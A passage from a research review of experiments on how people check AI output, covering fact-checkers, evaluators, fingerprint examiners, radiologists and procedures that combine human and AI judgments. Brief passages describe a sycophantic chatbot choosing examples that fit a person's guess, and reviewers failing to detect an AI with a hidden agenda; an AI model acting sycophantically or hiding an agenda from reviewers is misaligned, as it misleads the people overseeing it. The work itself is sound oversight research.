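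Practice probably explains part of the second improvement. The unassisted votes came from the first wave of the study, while the evidence votes came from a later wave that was open to all previous participants. When Jain and colleagues later collected both kinds of vote at the same time, the corresponding figures were 90.3% and 90.5%. They had also chosen the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

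Routing leaves many of the AI's errors unreviewed. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of those errors had scores above the threshold. Even perfect raters could have raised the final accuracy to only about 93.5%. That may be acceptable when the goal is to produce labels at low cost, but it leaves an obvious gap in a safety check, because the errors that escape review are the ones the AI was most confident about.

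Routing also depends on scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from graduate-level science and long documents to spotting deception. The AI alone answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and the best routing rule reached 69.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

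People could have added little even with perfect routing, because their majority vote was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The scores also failed to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, which most resemble overseeing an AI that may be misbehaving, the scores predicted the AI's mistakes no better than chance.

### What changed when raters had practice

In the last wave of their study, Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, many of whom now had experience with this and other fact-checking tasks. On the low-confidence sentences, unassisted raters were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%. Showing them the AI's evidence no longer had a detectable effect on accuracy. Showing them the full output, including the confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

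The overlap models described earlier offer one explanation. As raters learn to search well, they find many of the same pages as the AI, so they learn less from its quotations. The rationale and recommendation can still mislead them, so a display whose benefits and harms were once roughly equal becomes harmful overall. Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation. People could also take part in more than one group during this wave, so habits from one display could have carried over to another.

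These results combine all the low-confidence sentences, so it is unclear whether evidence still helped raters when the AI was right but somewhat reduced their accuracy when it was wrong. This wave is still the more relevant one for a team of experienced reviewers, and it gives no reason to expect that showing them the AI's sources would improve their accuracy. It does suggest that showing the sources lowers accuracy only a little, while showing the full output can lower it by several points.

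The best display also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Across all the sentences, including those where the AI was confident and usually right, raters with AI help were more accurate than raters without it but less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI's confidence was higher, some fuller displays worked better than evidence alone. Jain and colleagues tried showing evidence at low confidence and the full output at higher confidence, but this did not improve on using a single display throughout.

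### Sources against explanations in other fact-checking experiments

An earlier and much smaller experiment found a similar pattern with a weaker AI. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each worker judged 20 claims with one of five displays. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, wrote the explanations and was right on 78% of the claims. The single explanation included GPT-3.5's verdict. A separate search model chose the passages, which were ten paragraphs from Wikipedia.

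| What workers saw | Accuracy, AI-right cases | Accuracy, AI-wrong cases | Error correlation, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.10 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.23 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.50 |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% | 0.15 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.44 |

The correlations are calculated from the accuracy figures as before. Showing passages again raised the correlation without making people less accurate on cases the AI got wrong. Showing the explanation raised it much more because it made people less accurate on those cases.

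Raters had almost the same overall accuracy with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but explanations took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. An evaluation that reported only average accuracy would therefore have favoured explanations. Saving that time is an advantage if the AI is right often enough and its errors do little harm. Si and colleagues concluded that reading the passages was still the more reliable way to check a claim.

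Adding passages to the explanation did not undo its effect. Workers who saw both spent as long as those who saw only the passages, and most said they had based their judgments on the passages. Yet they were right on only 43% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 54% for workers who saw only the passages. With 16 workers per group, the size of that gap is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the Google DeepMind result, in which the fuller displays also included the evidence.

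Explanations for both answers worked better here than in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Compared with a single explanation, they raised workers' accuracy from 35% to 56% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the AI was right. Workers usually picked the answer with the more convincing explanation, which misled them when the model invented a fact to support the wrong answer. For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The model's explanation against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but its explanation in favour repeated that he was third, and some workers believed it. In other cases the model failed to argue for the false answer and supported the correct one twice, which revealed the correct answer. A better model would make that mistake less often, so showing both explanations might protect people less today.

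Si and colleagues' experiment does not isolate the effect of the rationale, because the single explanation also told workers the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues showed some raters the rationale without a verdict, and the loss on cases the AI got wrong could then have been due to chance. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) instead showed everyone the verdict and varied only the explanation. For each of eight claims, all 208 participants saw the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two source documents they could open on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then either used the AI's prediction or said the claim needed more research.

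Participants used wrong predictions 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were within chance. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen. (This is also the experiment behind the correlations between trust and the use of evidence reported earlier from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.)

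Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily cause over-reliance when people can inspect the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had the documents and the verdict, so the experiment cannot show that the documents protected anyone. It does show that people checked the documents less when they had an explanation, which would not be visible in accuracy figures. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% with one. If an explanation left out something important, the people who stopped reading early would be the ones to miss it.

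Placing the documents on the same screen may have mattered as much as providing them. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the sources were links to other websites, and people followed those links only 10% to 28% of the time. When the evidence is behind a link, raters may therefore often see only the recommendation.

### Two candidate answers

An alternative to hiding the AI's answer is to show its two most likely answers and let the reviewer choose. Xu and colleagues tested this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, with a short explanation for each answer. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right (p = .006) and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant.

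Xu and colleagues call this asymmetry over-reliance, though it doesn't meet the stricter definition, because people did no worse on questions the AI got wrong than they had done alone. The result is still disappointing, because a second answer should help most when the first is wrong. Participants tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, some used the suggestions without checking them.

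Seeing several answers did more harm in the looser comparison by Shi and colleagues, which was not limited to questions on which the AI was unsure. When the AI is unsure, its leading answer is weaker and people may find it easier to doubt, so Xu and colleagues' result may not apply to an AI's confident mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and sending people only the parts on which the AI had low confidence. This helped with long documents and with questions that needed several searches, but it did not improve results on the three deception tasks. When splitting up a conversation in which an AI might have a hidden agenda, the model produced questions about the topic, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Reviewers could therefore answer every part correctly without considering whether the AI had a hidden agenda.

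### A rationale without a recommendation

When people see the AI's reasons but not its recommendation, they have to work out the answer themselves. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* that this can help them learn. Participants compared pictures of two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. On some questions they saw only a relevant fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to apply it to the meals.

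Participants chose more accurately when they saw a fact but no recommendation than when they had no help. They also improved more on later questions about the same foods than they did after answering unaided and being told only "correct" or "not quite". In a separate experiment, participants saw the same kind of fact with a recommendation. Their choices again improved at the time, but they learned no more than they did from that feedback alone. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that a recommendation lets people act without thinking through the reason for it.

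Learning of this kind could make reviewers better at checking later cases, including those where the AI's output is hidden. But the simulated AI was always right, so the experiment did not test how people respond to false reasons. The study of architectural styles by Spitzer and colleagues suggests that people would learn from those too.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the design with an AI that was wrong on half of the cases. In their experiment, 302 people judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI explained itself by giving each feature of the house, such as its age or location, a weight for or against a price band:

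weight = log [P(feature | this band) / P(feature | the other bands)]

A positive weight means the feature is more typical of houses in that band than of other houses. Le and colleagues call these weights evidence, but they count as a rationale in this report because the model computes them.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with it when it was right |
|---|---|---|
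| Recommendation and its weights | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Weights for the AI's choice, with the choice hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Weights for all three bands, with the choice hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the recommendation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 20 points. When people saw the weights for only one unnamed band, they also rejected far more right answers. Many found these weights hard to interpret and relied instead on the plain facts about the house. Showing weights for every band reduced agreement with wrong answers almost as much, with a much smaller increase in rejected right answers. People in this group also assigned more accurate probabilities to the three bands than people in either of the other groups.

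This third display follows Miller's proposal in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that an AI should give evidence for and against whichever options the person is considering, without necessarily recommending one. The experiment supports this approach over an ordinary recommendation. It had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether the 53% who agreed with wrong answers were following the weights or would have made the same mistakes alone.

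### When selected evidence misleads

Hiding the AI's recommendation does little if the remaining material supports only one answer. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, every weight favoured a medium price and strong weights counted against a high one, but the true answer was high. In a follow-up experiment in which people explained their choices, everyone who saw the weights for all three price bands chose medium. The recommendation was hidden, but anyone who added up the weights would have reproduced it.

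Quotations from real sources can be incomplete, though they seem safer to show than a model's weights because a reader can judge them without trusting the model. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages lacked some of the necessary facts for almost one claim in five. GPT-3.5, which wrote its explanations from the same passages, was right on 80.4% of claims when the passages were complete and 67.6% when they were not. People who read the passages were also less accurate when facts were missing. They had the same gap in their information as the AI. Showing reviewers the AI's sources can therefore create shared errors, even though it prevents the errors that a verdict would cause.

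Choosing which information to show people can do harm even when all of it is true and relevant. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another set that obeyed the rule. One version of the chatbot chose sets that also fit the person's guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for "increases by two". Only 8.4% of the people who received these sets found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sets of even numbers.

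Batista and Griffiths show that an ideal Bayesian would have the same trouble if they took the chosen examples for a fair sample. Suppose the person has seen some data d₀, guesses a rule in proportion to its current probability, and then sees an example d₁ generated from that guess. Averaged over all the guesses and examples that might arise,

E[p(rule | d₀, d₁)] = p(rule | d₀)

On average, people get no closer to the truth, because the examples reflect only what they already believed. But each person grows more confident in the rule they guessed, because every new example fits it.

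In that experiment, the chatbot chose examples to fit the person's guess. A reviewer would face a similar problem if an AI chose quotations to fit its own verdict. If the AI showed three genuine travel pages that call the Sydney Harbour Bridge the longest, the reviewer would learn little beyond the hidden verdict, but the pages would look like three independent reasons to believe it.

Jain and colleagues' evidence was open to this risk. Raters saw quotations from a run of the AI that had reached its majority verdict, so when that verdict was wrong, the quotations came from a run that had reached the wrong answer. It is encouraging that raters did no worse with them. The AI may often have found good quotations but drawn the wrong conclusion, in which case a reader could do better with the same material. Raters could also look through the other search results, including pages the AI had chosen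 not to quote, and run their own searches. Reviewers would lack both safeguards if they saw only the selected quotations or had no time to search.

Removing source names would weaken the check further. Warren and colleagues hid the names so that participants' opinions of particular publishers would not affect the results. Participants then tried to use each document's style to guess how reliable it was, and some trusted documents with statistics more, although statistics are as easy to quote selectively as sentences.

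Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted cases by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was sound. The 64.0% accuracy on cases the AI got wrong may therefore combine a gain where the quotations were good with a loss where they were misleading. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to grade the quotations and compare raters' accuracy on the sentences where the AI had left out the decisive source.

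## Experiments with evaluators, fingerprint examiners and clinicians

Wrong AI output also misleads professionals working in their own field, and experience reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The evidence on rationales is less consistent. In a competition for social ventures, written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations without improving their decisions. Primary care doctors diagnosing skin conditions did best without reasons, while radiologists did best with long ones. These results conflict partly because the experiments varied different things. Some added a rationale to a fixed recommendation, others changed only the recommendation, and the radiology experiment changed both at once.

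### Screening proposals with and without a rationale

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for ventures that tackle social problems. In the first round, screeners use a standard checklist to decide whether each entry is good enough to go further. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in one such round. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 real entries to a health equity challenge. The team counted 72 of the evaluators as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 came from the wider community.

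Evaluators worked either alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. The recommendation was the same in both AI conditions, so any difference between them is due to the rationale.

Evaluators who saw AI output were 19% more likely to side with the AI, especially when it recommended rejection. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the 2026 version of the study, evaluators agreed with GPT-4 roughly 75% of the time with either AI display and 54% when they worked alone. Those working alone never saw the recommendation, so 54% is the baseline rate of agreement, and the display accounts for the other 21 points or so.

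If total agreement was about the same with and without a rationale, the rationale must mainly have changed which recommendations people followed. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier version of the study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, suggests which ones. When GPT-4 failed an entry on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed its recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the criterion was objective, meaning a matter of measurable fact. Experts responded the same way as everyone else.

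This fits the argument about verification from the laboratory studies. An evaluator can check a factual claim against the application, but cannot check a well-written opinion that the idea lacks promise. Expertise in the field did not visibly protect evaluators, perhaps because experts could not look up the answer to a question of taste either.

The team's account of decision quality has changed. In the 2025 version, they reported that both AI conditions beat unaided screening and that rationales brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a 2026 version in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Evaluators who also saw rationales were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, and they rejected substantially more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. They also made fewer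 productive overrides, the researchers' term for recognising a flawed recommendation and deciding against it.

These are two analyses of the same experiment, so the later one is not an independent replication. Both support the finding that rationales increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone. It is less certain whether evaluators with rationales did better than evaluators with no AI, because the two analyses disagree.

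Lane and colleagues have also changed their interpretation of overrides. In the earliest version, evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry overrode it more often, particularly when they had a rationale. Lane and colleagues took this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but it could equally mean that evaluators who already disagreed were looking for reasons to say so. By 2026 they had concluded that rationales suppress useful overrides because evaluators read the text instead of checking for themselves.

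Okoone reports that the rationales also had a benefit, in that evaluators let through fewer weak entries. This is what one would expect if people simply became more willing to reject. That is a poor trade in a first round, where weak entries that pass will be reviewed again but rejected ones will not. It might suit fraud screening, where an unnecessary second look does little harm.

"Wrong" here means in disagreement with a panel of four experts, because nobody knows which ventures would have succeeded. If the panel and GPT-4 both favoured conventional proposals, the benchmark would miss the most serious mistakes. The 2025 version mentions some evidence that rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional, high-potential entries.

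### Fingerprint lists with the match in the wrong place

A ranked list can influence people even without an explanation. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer system compares it with a database and returns the closest candidates, usually in order of a similarity score. An examiner then compares the prints and decides whether any candidate left the fingerprint. Most successful searches put the right person at the top, so examiners have good reason to expect the match there.

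Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested what happens when that expectation is wrong. As part of normal casework, they gave 23 examiners 3,680 computer-generated lists of 15 candidates each, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed first, last or near one end.

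The true match's position on the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When they identified the wrong person, they tended to pick someone near the top, even when the true match was further down. Position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. The scores attached to the matching prints had no detectable effect.

The scores did no measurable harm but the ranking did, so a laboratory that hid only the scores would leave the harmful part of the display in place. The ranking is itself a rough confidence score, since it shows the examiner which candidate the system rated most likely.

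This does not show that scores are harmless. Examiners who can see the ranking already have most of the information in the scores, so showing the scores as well adds little. If a laboratory shuffled the list but left the scores visible, examiners could use them to work out the original order, and the scores might start to matter. A designer who wants to remove the system's influence would have to hide both the ranking and the scores. The earlier experiment with randomly assigned face-match scores could not separate the effect of the scores from that of the ranking, because the highest score always came first.

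Shuffling adds work, because an examiner who goes down a shuffled list of 15 and stops at the match will make eight comparisons on average, instead of one when the match is at the top. Requiring examiners to compare every candidate before naming anyone would also guard against stopping too soon at a lookalike, but that takes 15 comparisons each time.

Dror and Wertheim deliberately put the match in unusual places on their lists, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often examiners go wrong in everyday searches. The results do show what happens when the computer ranks candidates badly, which is when an independent examiner is most useful.

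### Clinicians given right and wrong recommendations

Medical researchers have run similar tests in which they varied an AI's recommendation without including explanations. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggested categories for mammograms, some of them wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, although accuracy fell least among the most experienced.

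In *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats such findings as a warning signal and not as settled, because they come from single studies or studies with limited designs. Comparing readings made with right and wrong suggestions also cannot measure over-reliance in the strict sense, because that would require unaided readings of the same mammograms.

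Training doctors in AI literacy does not seem to solve the problem. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians with this training still made mistakes because of a model's wrong advice.

The best evidence for showing clinicians an AI's output comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on live video. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 40.4% of patients without the software and 54.8% with it. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 20.3% and 29.1%. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small and easy to overlook.

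Finding a tiny growth on a video is hard, but checking a spot the software has marked takes a moment, just as checking a route drawn on a large maze is easier than finding one. The doctor also keeps watching the rest of the screen. But a detection rate does not show whether doctors became more likely to overlook growths the software had not marked, since the extra detections could outnumber the growths they missed.

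Results were less favourable for open-ended diagnosis. In the one randomized trial that Sánchez found, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained almost nothing from an assistant that outperformed them, so under-reliance can be as much of a problem among professionals as over-reliance.

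### Explaining a fixed diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) tested whether an AI's explanations help clinicians notice its systematic bias when diagnosing patients from written cases. Predictions from a deliberately biased model made the clinicians less accurate, and adding explanations did not undo the harm. Explanations can therefore fail as a safeguard even if they do no extra damage.

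In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of AI explanation in two populations. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Everyone with AI help saw a prediction and a confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret pictures. The AI was right on ten of each person's twelve images.

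| What members of the public saw | Change in accuracy, AI-right cases | Change, AI-wrong cases | Change, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| The same, with a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same, with written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Going down the table, the gains grow when the AI was right, and so do the losses when it was wrong. Written reasons were the most persuasive and had the best average result only because right predictions outnumbered wrong ones by five to one. Compared with showing the prediction and score alone, they added about 5 points when the AI was right and subtracted about 6.5 when it was wrong. Even low-quality reasons persuaded people when the prediction was correct.

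The 153 primary care physicians in the same project had a harder task: they looked at pictures of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses without a list to choose from. Showing them only the AI's prediction and confidence score improved their first-choice diagnoses the most. Written reasons did not mislead the physicians, although they had misled the public, and Xu and colleagues report that experienced physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT IMES, one of the institutes involved, also describes clinicians as unharmed by incorrect assistance.

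That resilience is less impressive because the physicians had few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they could not have lost the 15 to 21 points that the public lost.

The physicians were also reluctant to accept correct advice. The AI was right in roughly 79% of the cases, but with its help the physicians' first diagnosis was correct about 33% of the time. They therefore ranked the right diagnosis first in at most about four in ten of the cases the AI got right. Their accuracy rose to about 60% when the researchers counted all three diagnoses, so many physicians seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without ranking it first. In signal detection terms, they may have resisted bad advice partly because they had a strict criterion for accepting any advice.

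The two groups did different tasks, so their results cannot isolate the effect of medical training. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, describes the contrast more cautiously. It reports that explanations have much less influence on people with clinical training, but still have some.

When the AI was wrong, participants in both groups who saw its output before making their own diagnosis did worse than those who made their diagnosis first. Thus, even physicians who were otherwise hard to mislead could be influenced before they had made their own diagnosis.

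### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The strongest result in favour of showing professionals a rationale comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4 output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

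Radiologists who read the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short output (P = .040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's mistakes. Their detailed figures support the gain in accuracy much better than they support this explanation.

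| | Short output | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with sound reasons | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with faulty reasons | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25.0% to 30.6% | 63.3% to 80.0% | 30.4% |

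(The ranges in the last row separate wrong diagnoses with sound reasons from those with faulty ones. Step-by-step reasoning never combined sound reasons with a wrong diagnosis.)

Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as the group with the short output, so the claim that reasoning improves error detection holds only in comparison with the ranked list. They were also just as willing to accept a right diagnosis when the reasons for it were faulty, which suggests that they were not judging the diagnosis by the quality of the argument.

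GPT-4's accuracy accounts for part of the 7.2-point lead. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and here GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right out of 20 than it did with the short format. If radiologists follow correct diagnoses nine times in ten, that one case could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the lead.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. They first ran a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and the step-by-step format still outperformed the short one (P = .016). They then kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy on these was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short output, and the format no longer had a significant effect. The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases,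 and with accuracy that high, GPT-4 must have been right on nearly all of them. This comparison is fair to both formats but provides almost no evidence about cases where the AI was wrong.

After the researchers accounted for the radiologists' experience and familiarity with technology, the difference between the step-by-step and short formats was no longer significant at the usual 5% level (P = .081). The short output also contained more than a recommendation. It averaged 63 words, some of which paraphrased the case, against 189 for the step-by-step version, so the experiment compared more reasoning with less.

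Marusich and colleagues found signs that lay people followed a language model's wrong predictions more when it gave reasons. But radiologists who read a long argument for a wrong diagnosis resisted it about 70% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who read a short one. This counts against a simple rule that rationales mislead, though four wrong diagnoses are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The two results may differ because an expert can check each step against the scan, while someone predicting a stranger's exam result has nothing to check the reasons against.

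The ranked list did worst on cases where the AI was wrong, although doctors commonly use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first for seven of the 20 patients, and the right one was lower on the list for three of those seven. Radiologists still followed the first entry most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for others. The list's lower accuracy makes a direct comparison unfair here too, but the result agrees with the fingerprint experiment, in which people also tended to follow wrong answers placed at the top.

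The radiology and dermatology experiments therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. Xu and colleagues kept the prediction fixed and added explanations afterwards, so their experiment is the better test of whether a rationale is worth showing. Spitzer and colleagues tested whole output formats, which is more useful to a hospital choosing how to prompt a model. A hospital could also have the model reason step by step, for the extra accuracy, and show doctors only the diagnosis, but neither team tested this. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so no format achieved complementary performance.

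### A heatmap first and the diagnosis afterwards

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed an AI's output in stages to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in some hospitals also interpret them. Participants first judged each image of an arm or hand without the AI's output. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI and judged the image again. After going through all of a patient's images, they saw the AI's classification, "pathology" or "no pathology", with a percentage confidence score.

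The AI had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study. The experiment shows how people respond to a system that works badly on new images, a common worry when hospitals buy software developed elsewhere.

| Accuracy | Before AI output | After heatmap | After diagnosis and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI-right cases | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
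| Students, AI-wrong cases | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, AI-right cases | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified, AI-wrong cases | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heatmap helped very little. Across both groups, accuracy stayed at 49.2% on cases the AI got right and fell from 62.3% to 58.8% on cases it got wrong. On images from patients with an injury or disease, accuracy fell significantly after participants saw the heatmap. Even with the AI's verdict hidden, the heatmap was not a useful prompt for independent thought, unlike the relevant fact about food in Gajos and Mamykina's experiment. Bright patches show a radiographer which areas the AI focused on, but not what it concluded or why.

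The diagnosis and score made a larger difference. Over the whole sequence, accuracy rose by 13.4 points on cases the AI got right, a significant gain, and fell by 4.8 points on cases it got wrong, which was not significant. On the cases the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students also said more often that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (32.7% of responses against 19.3%).

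Before they saw any AI output, participants did better on the cases the AI got wrong than on those it got right. Their errors were therefore slightly negatively correlated with the AI's (about −0.13 by the formula used for the fact-checkers), which is ideal for mutual checking. After they saw the full output, the correlation was about +0.05. Overall accuracy rose from 52% to 61%, but the share of cases that both got wrong also rose, from 16% to 18%.

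Some of that improvement may not be due to the AI. Participants gave their first two judgments on single images but their last on the whole examination, after seeing all its images again. A fracture can be visible from only some angles, so participants would be expected to do better with the full set. Rainey and colleagues asked for a judgment at that point, just before they revealed the diagnosis, but left it out of the analysis. Including it would have separated the effect of the AI from that of a second look. Since a second look should help on all cases, the fall in accuracy on cases the AI got wrong may understate the AI's influence.

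Confidence scores could not have reliably warned people of errors. For one patient, the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. Participants did notice that something was wrong, and their average trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the study. But every participant saw the heatmap first and then the verdict together with its score, so the experiment cannot show which part of the output did the harm or whether another order would have been better.

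### When unaided skill declines

Regular use of AI may change how well professionals work without it, so their unassisted performance may not be the fixed baseline that all of these comparisons assume. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors' unassisted adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became part of their routine. Other things may have changed over the same period, so this study alone cannot establish the cause.

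If the decline is real, hiding the AI's output on some cases would not immediately restore a fully independent check. Doctors who have come to depend on marks on the screen may miss growths without them, including some they would once have found. Hospitals that want to rely on unaided judgment would need to measure it regularly and give staff enough unaided cases to keep in practice.

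## Studies that keep the two judgments apart and combine them afterwards

A procedure can use an AI's answer without showing it to the reviewer. If a fact-checker marks the sentence about the Sydney Harbour Bridge inaccurate and the AI has marked it accurate, software can compare the two answers and send the sentence to a second fact-checker. Neither person sees the AI's verdict, so it cannot sway them, but the disagreement shows that either the first fact-checker or the AI has made a mistake. In a large reanalysis of existing data, a procedure of this kind was more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice, but worse at catching the AI's errors.

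### How the hybrid confirmation tree works

The procedure is called the hybrid confirmation tree, and it has three steps:

1. A person and the AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person, the tiebreaker, judges the case without seeing the AI's output, and the tiebreaker's answer is final.

On a question with two possible answers, this amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the third vote is collected only when the first two disagree. At least one person always supports the final answer.

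Let pH be the probability that a person is right and pAI the probability that the AI is right. If all errors are independent, then

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)pH + (1 − pH)pAI·pH

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and both people are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right. With the figures from the earlier worked example, 75% for people and 80% for the AI, accuracy is 0.60 + 0.1125 + 0.15 = 86.25%. The tree needs a tiebreaker in 35% of cases.

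| Procedure | AI-right cases | AI-wrong cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One person who sees the AI's recommendation | 87.5% | 52.5% | 80.5% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 93.75% | 56.25% | 86.25% |
| Majority of three people without AI | 84.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

The tree has the best average, but on cases the AI gets wrong, it does much worse than one person working alone. The AI has not influenced anyone in this example, but it has a vote, so when it is wrong, both people must be right to overrule it. Three people voting without the AI would catch far more of its errors, but this would take more labour and give a slightly lower average.

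### The reanalysis of ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on the ten datasets mentioned earlier, which contain over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin lesions, deepfakes, news headlines and the risk that an offender will be rearrested. They simulated the procedure instead of running it with live participants. For each case, they calculated what the tree would have decided given the AI's answer and the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. They compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

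The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. The interval included zero in four datasets, so the evidence is stronger for an average gain than for a gain on any particular task.

Some of that gain came from extra labour. The tree needed a second person to break ties for 49% of hotel reviews, 22% of book reviews and 20% of the lesions judged by expert endoscopists, which was the lowest share. The people with AI advice had no second person to consult. A fairer test would give them one, since a second opinion might help even without the tree.

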